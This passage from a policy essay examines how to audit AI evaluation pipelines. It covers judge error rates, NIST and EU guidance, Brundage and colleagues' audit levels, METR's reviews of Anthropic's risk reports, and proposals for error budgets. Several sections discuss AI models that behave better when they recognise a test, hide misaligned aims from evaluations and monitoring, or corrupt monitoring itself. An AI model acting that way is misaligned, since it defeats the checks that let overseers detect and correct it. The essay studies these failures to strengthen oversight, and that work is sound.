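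NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, gives an example of why the split is useful. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical statements are valid. On the table task, the models' results varied less when a question was repeated, but more from one question to the next, than on the logic task. Adding questions would be the better way to make the estimate more precise for the table task, while repeated runs would help more with the logic task.

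The auditor of a safety pipeline usually wants the generalized figure, because a judge's miss rate on 300 labelled answers matters only as evidence about the answers it will grade later. But the variance formulas don't measure whether the judge grades correctly. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of the correct answers in the example, the score would fall by about four points, and neither interval would show why.

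AI 200-2, also a draft, describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own tests for anything from statistical models to AI agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Comments closed on 6 October 2026. Because the method suits organisations with different goals, it won't give them comparable error figures unless they agree on what to measure.

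### Validation on a representative sample

The International Network comes closest to recommending the audit's first step. It advises testers to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and calls this one of the most important procedural differences from human grading. It gives the same advice for software that scans transcripts for cheating or other behaviour, which covers some of the components that act as judges without being called judges.

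The recommendation doesn't specify who the humans should be, how many answers they should label or what error is acceptable. It also doesn't separate misses from false alarms. When failures are rare, a representative sample contains too few of them to estimate the miss rate precisely. For example, a sample of 500 answers from the medical-advice assistant would contain about ten unsafe ones. If a judge missed one of the ten, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. To get a useful estimate, the auditor has to over-sample suspect answers.

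The Network's document treats prediction-powered inference as optional, along with using several judges and measuring their agreement. An evaluator could measure agreement as advised and still know nothing about the cases the judges miss together.

The document mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. An audit of unsafe medical advice mainly tests how a system tends to behave, so the Network's advice applies to it only by analogy.

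Some of the Network's advice is more detailed than the error audit. It tells evaluators to keep the judge's logs as well as those of the system under test, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. Another auditor could use these records to reconstruct why a judge passed an answer. The Network also warns that automating grading can push testers towards whatever a machine can score easily, and tells them to treat the choice to automate as an explicit step in the design.

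### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of the most capable models. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means a result is sound for the conditions tested, and a judge that misses many unsafe answers undermines it. External validity means the result holds in real use, which depends partly on whether the judge's error rates stay similar there. A provider could therefore use an error audit as evidence for both. Reproducibility is easier to show but is weaker evidence that a result is correct, because a judge that always passes a drug dose in the wrong unit gives the same wrong result each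 time.

These requirements don't include an error rate or a method for combining judges. Elsewhere in the chapter, providers commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and deciding whether their model meets them. This resembles the audit's last step, but it concerns large-scale risks rather than the errors of one evaluation pipeline.

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, well ahead of the Article 9 duties for high-risk systems. The general-purpose duties fall on the model's provider, so a company that builds a medical assistant on another company's model would not usually have to carry out the evaluations in Appendix 3.

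### Levels of assurance for frontier developers

An audit of a frontier developer, a company whose models are at or near the state of the art, covers far more than one pipeline. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check the company's claims about safety and security using non-public information. Their four levels differ in how much the auditors have to take on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
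|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access through an interface, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, sample logs and interviews | Carelessness and favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
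| 3, high | Years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

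Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures loose estimates. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged level 3 to be very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

The levels describe confidence in words. In the example given for level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the tests would have detected that ability, which an error audit could help estimate. If a judge graded the system's attack code and missed half of the working examples, finding nothing would be much weaker evidence.

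At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests. This can expose a misreported score, but if they run the same judge on the same answers, they will reproduce its mistakes. Adding a few hundred expert labels would let them check whether the score was right.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to detect misaligned behaviour. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and METR noted some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed.

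METR had found what an error audit would call misses, but it could not calculate a miss rate because nobody knew how many such behaviours there were. It also wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That public use is evidence from outside the tests, much like a sample of live answers, though rare or hidden failures could easily go undetected.

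Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight main claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Suppose these phrases mean a 2% chance of such misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards work. If the two are independent, the chance of having such misalignment and the safeguards failing is 0.8%. But a model that can hide its aims during tests may also be good at hiding them from monitoring. If the safeguards would stop such a model only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 1.8%. The dependence matters here as it does for two judges in sequence, even though neither probability comes from measurement.

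The report's listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review deserves less weight than an outsider's, because Claude may share blind spots with the models under assessment.

METR replied to the misalignment section in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

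This is a serious doubt even though the two sides agree on the conclusion. A test that gives the same reassuring result whether the risk is high or low has a Youden's J of zero, so its result provides no evidence about the risk. An error audit could in principle measure how close a test's J is to zero, but it would need models known to be misaligned, and developers have few realistic ones.

### Access and the right to publish

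Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. Anthropic has since given METR better terms. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

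The six METR staff have equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

Redaction can remove most of the evidence a reader needs to check a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

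A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that an outside reviewer with access can still publish its disagreement. METR agreed that the models in question had posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

An error audit requires less secrecy than an assessment like this. A developer can publish a table of misses and false alarms without revealing the prompts, the answers or how it trained the model. Outsiders could then recalculate the system error, but they would still have to trust someone who had seen the answers and their labels.

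### What an error calculation leaves out

The figures in an error budget can all be correct while the company's overall risk is high. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor examines one part of a company and wrongly treats it as representative of the whole. For example, the developer of the medical-advice assistant might have a well-tested public version and a less restricted one built for a hospital chain. The developer might also change a filter or add a search tool after the audit. Safe answers to single questions could become dangerous when other software combines them into a treatment plan.

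Incentives can distort an audit even when every calculation is right. Suppose a pipeline misses 5% of unsafe answers, and the developer commissions five audits of it, each using a different set of 300 unsafe answers, then publishes only the best result. The lowest of the five measured miss rates will typically be about 3.5%. Nothing in the published table would look wrong, but an auditor who can read internal records and interview staff might find the other four audits.

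An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and developing payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. Anthropic likewise writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

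Someone also has to check whether the pipeline tests the right thing. The experts and judges might agree perfectly on whether each individual answer is safe, while the real danger is that users stop seeing their doctor after months of reassuring advice, which a better judge would not reveal. The International Network recommends writing down exactly what a test is meant to measure, what it leaves out and how it relates to real use. It also warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests they are being tested.

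Finally, auditors of a whole company look at how it makes decisions. They can use release checklists, records of exceptions and interviews to find out whether managers routinely override failed tests. If managers do, the pipeline whose system error was measured has little influence on what the company releases.

### Whether to require error budgets

A legal or contractual requirement for error budgets would make pipelines easier to compare. At present, the makers of two medical assistants could both claim to have validated their judges against human labels. A hospital that also saw each pipeline's miss rate, false-alarm rate and intervals might learn that one misses 3% of unsafe answers and the other 15%.

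A requirement would also clarify who is responsible for what. If the developer had to set an error limit before testing and name the person who accepted the remaining risk, investigators could later tell whether the pipeline had exceeded its limit or the limit had been too high. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. They propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Such a body could recalculate an error budget far more easily than it could check an auditor's general impression.

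The cost depends mostly on the expertise that the labels require. If two clinicians each label 1,300 answers at three minutes per answer, they need 130 hours in total, which costs $26,000 at $200 an hour. That is less than a tenth of the estimated cost of the cheapest frontier audit. But if the answers concern dangerous biology and each takes an hour to check, labelling the same number takes 2,600 hours from experts who are already scarce, and a small developer might not be able to hire them at any reasonable price. Sharing one set of labelled answers between companies would save only part of this work, because a judge's error rates can vary with the system whose answers it grades.

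Developers could also meet a numerical limit without making anything safer. Suppose a pipeline misses 2% of blatantly unsafe answers and 18% of subtle ones. Its miss rate is 10% if the two kinds are equally common in the audit set, but 4.4% if 85% of the unsafe answers are blatant. The pipeline would then pass a 5% limit with no change to any judge. A lenient rule for answers on which experts disagree can also lower the measured miss rate. Even with a fair sample, a pipeline could easily meet a limit on misses alone by flagging every answer, so the requirement would have to cover false alarms as well.

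Requiring a number can take attention away from risks that are harder to count. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and a table of error rates lends itself to that. Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standard claims about this risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Models may also do well on existing tests simply because training taught them to. The judges' miss rate means little if nobody can reliably recognise the behaviour they are supposed to catch.

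That objection is strong for loss of control but weak for wrong drug doses, which pharmacists can identify and count. A requirement should therefore begin with uses where qualified people can label failures with reasonable agreement. It could also become stricter as the stakes rise, just as the bank agencies expect more rigorous checks of models that matter more to a bank's business.

Within those uses, a duty to publish the measurements is easier to defend than a common limit on error. Most ways to game a limit involve the choice of answers or labels, so an outside auditor should draw the sample and choose the experts. The developer should publish both error rates with their intervals, the joint misses, the rule for disputed answers and the untested conditions. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, likewise stressed expertise and repeatable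 tests alongside access. Regulators could set common limits later, when enough published audits show which error rates developers can achieve and at what cost.
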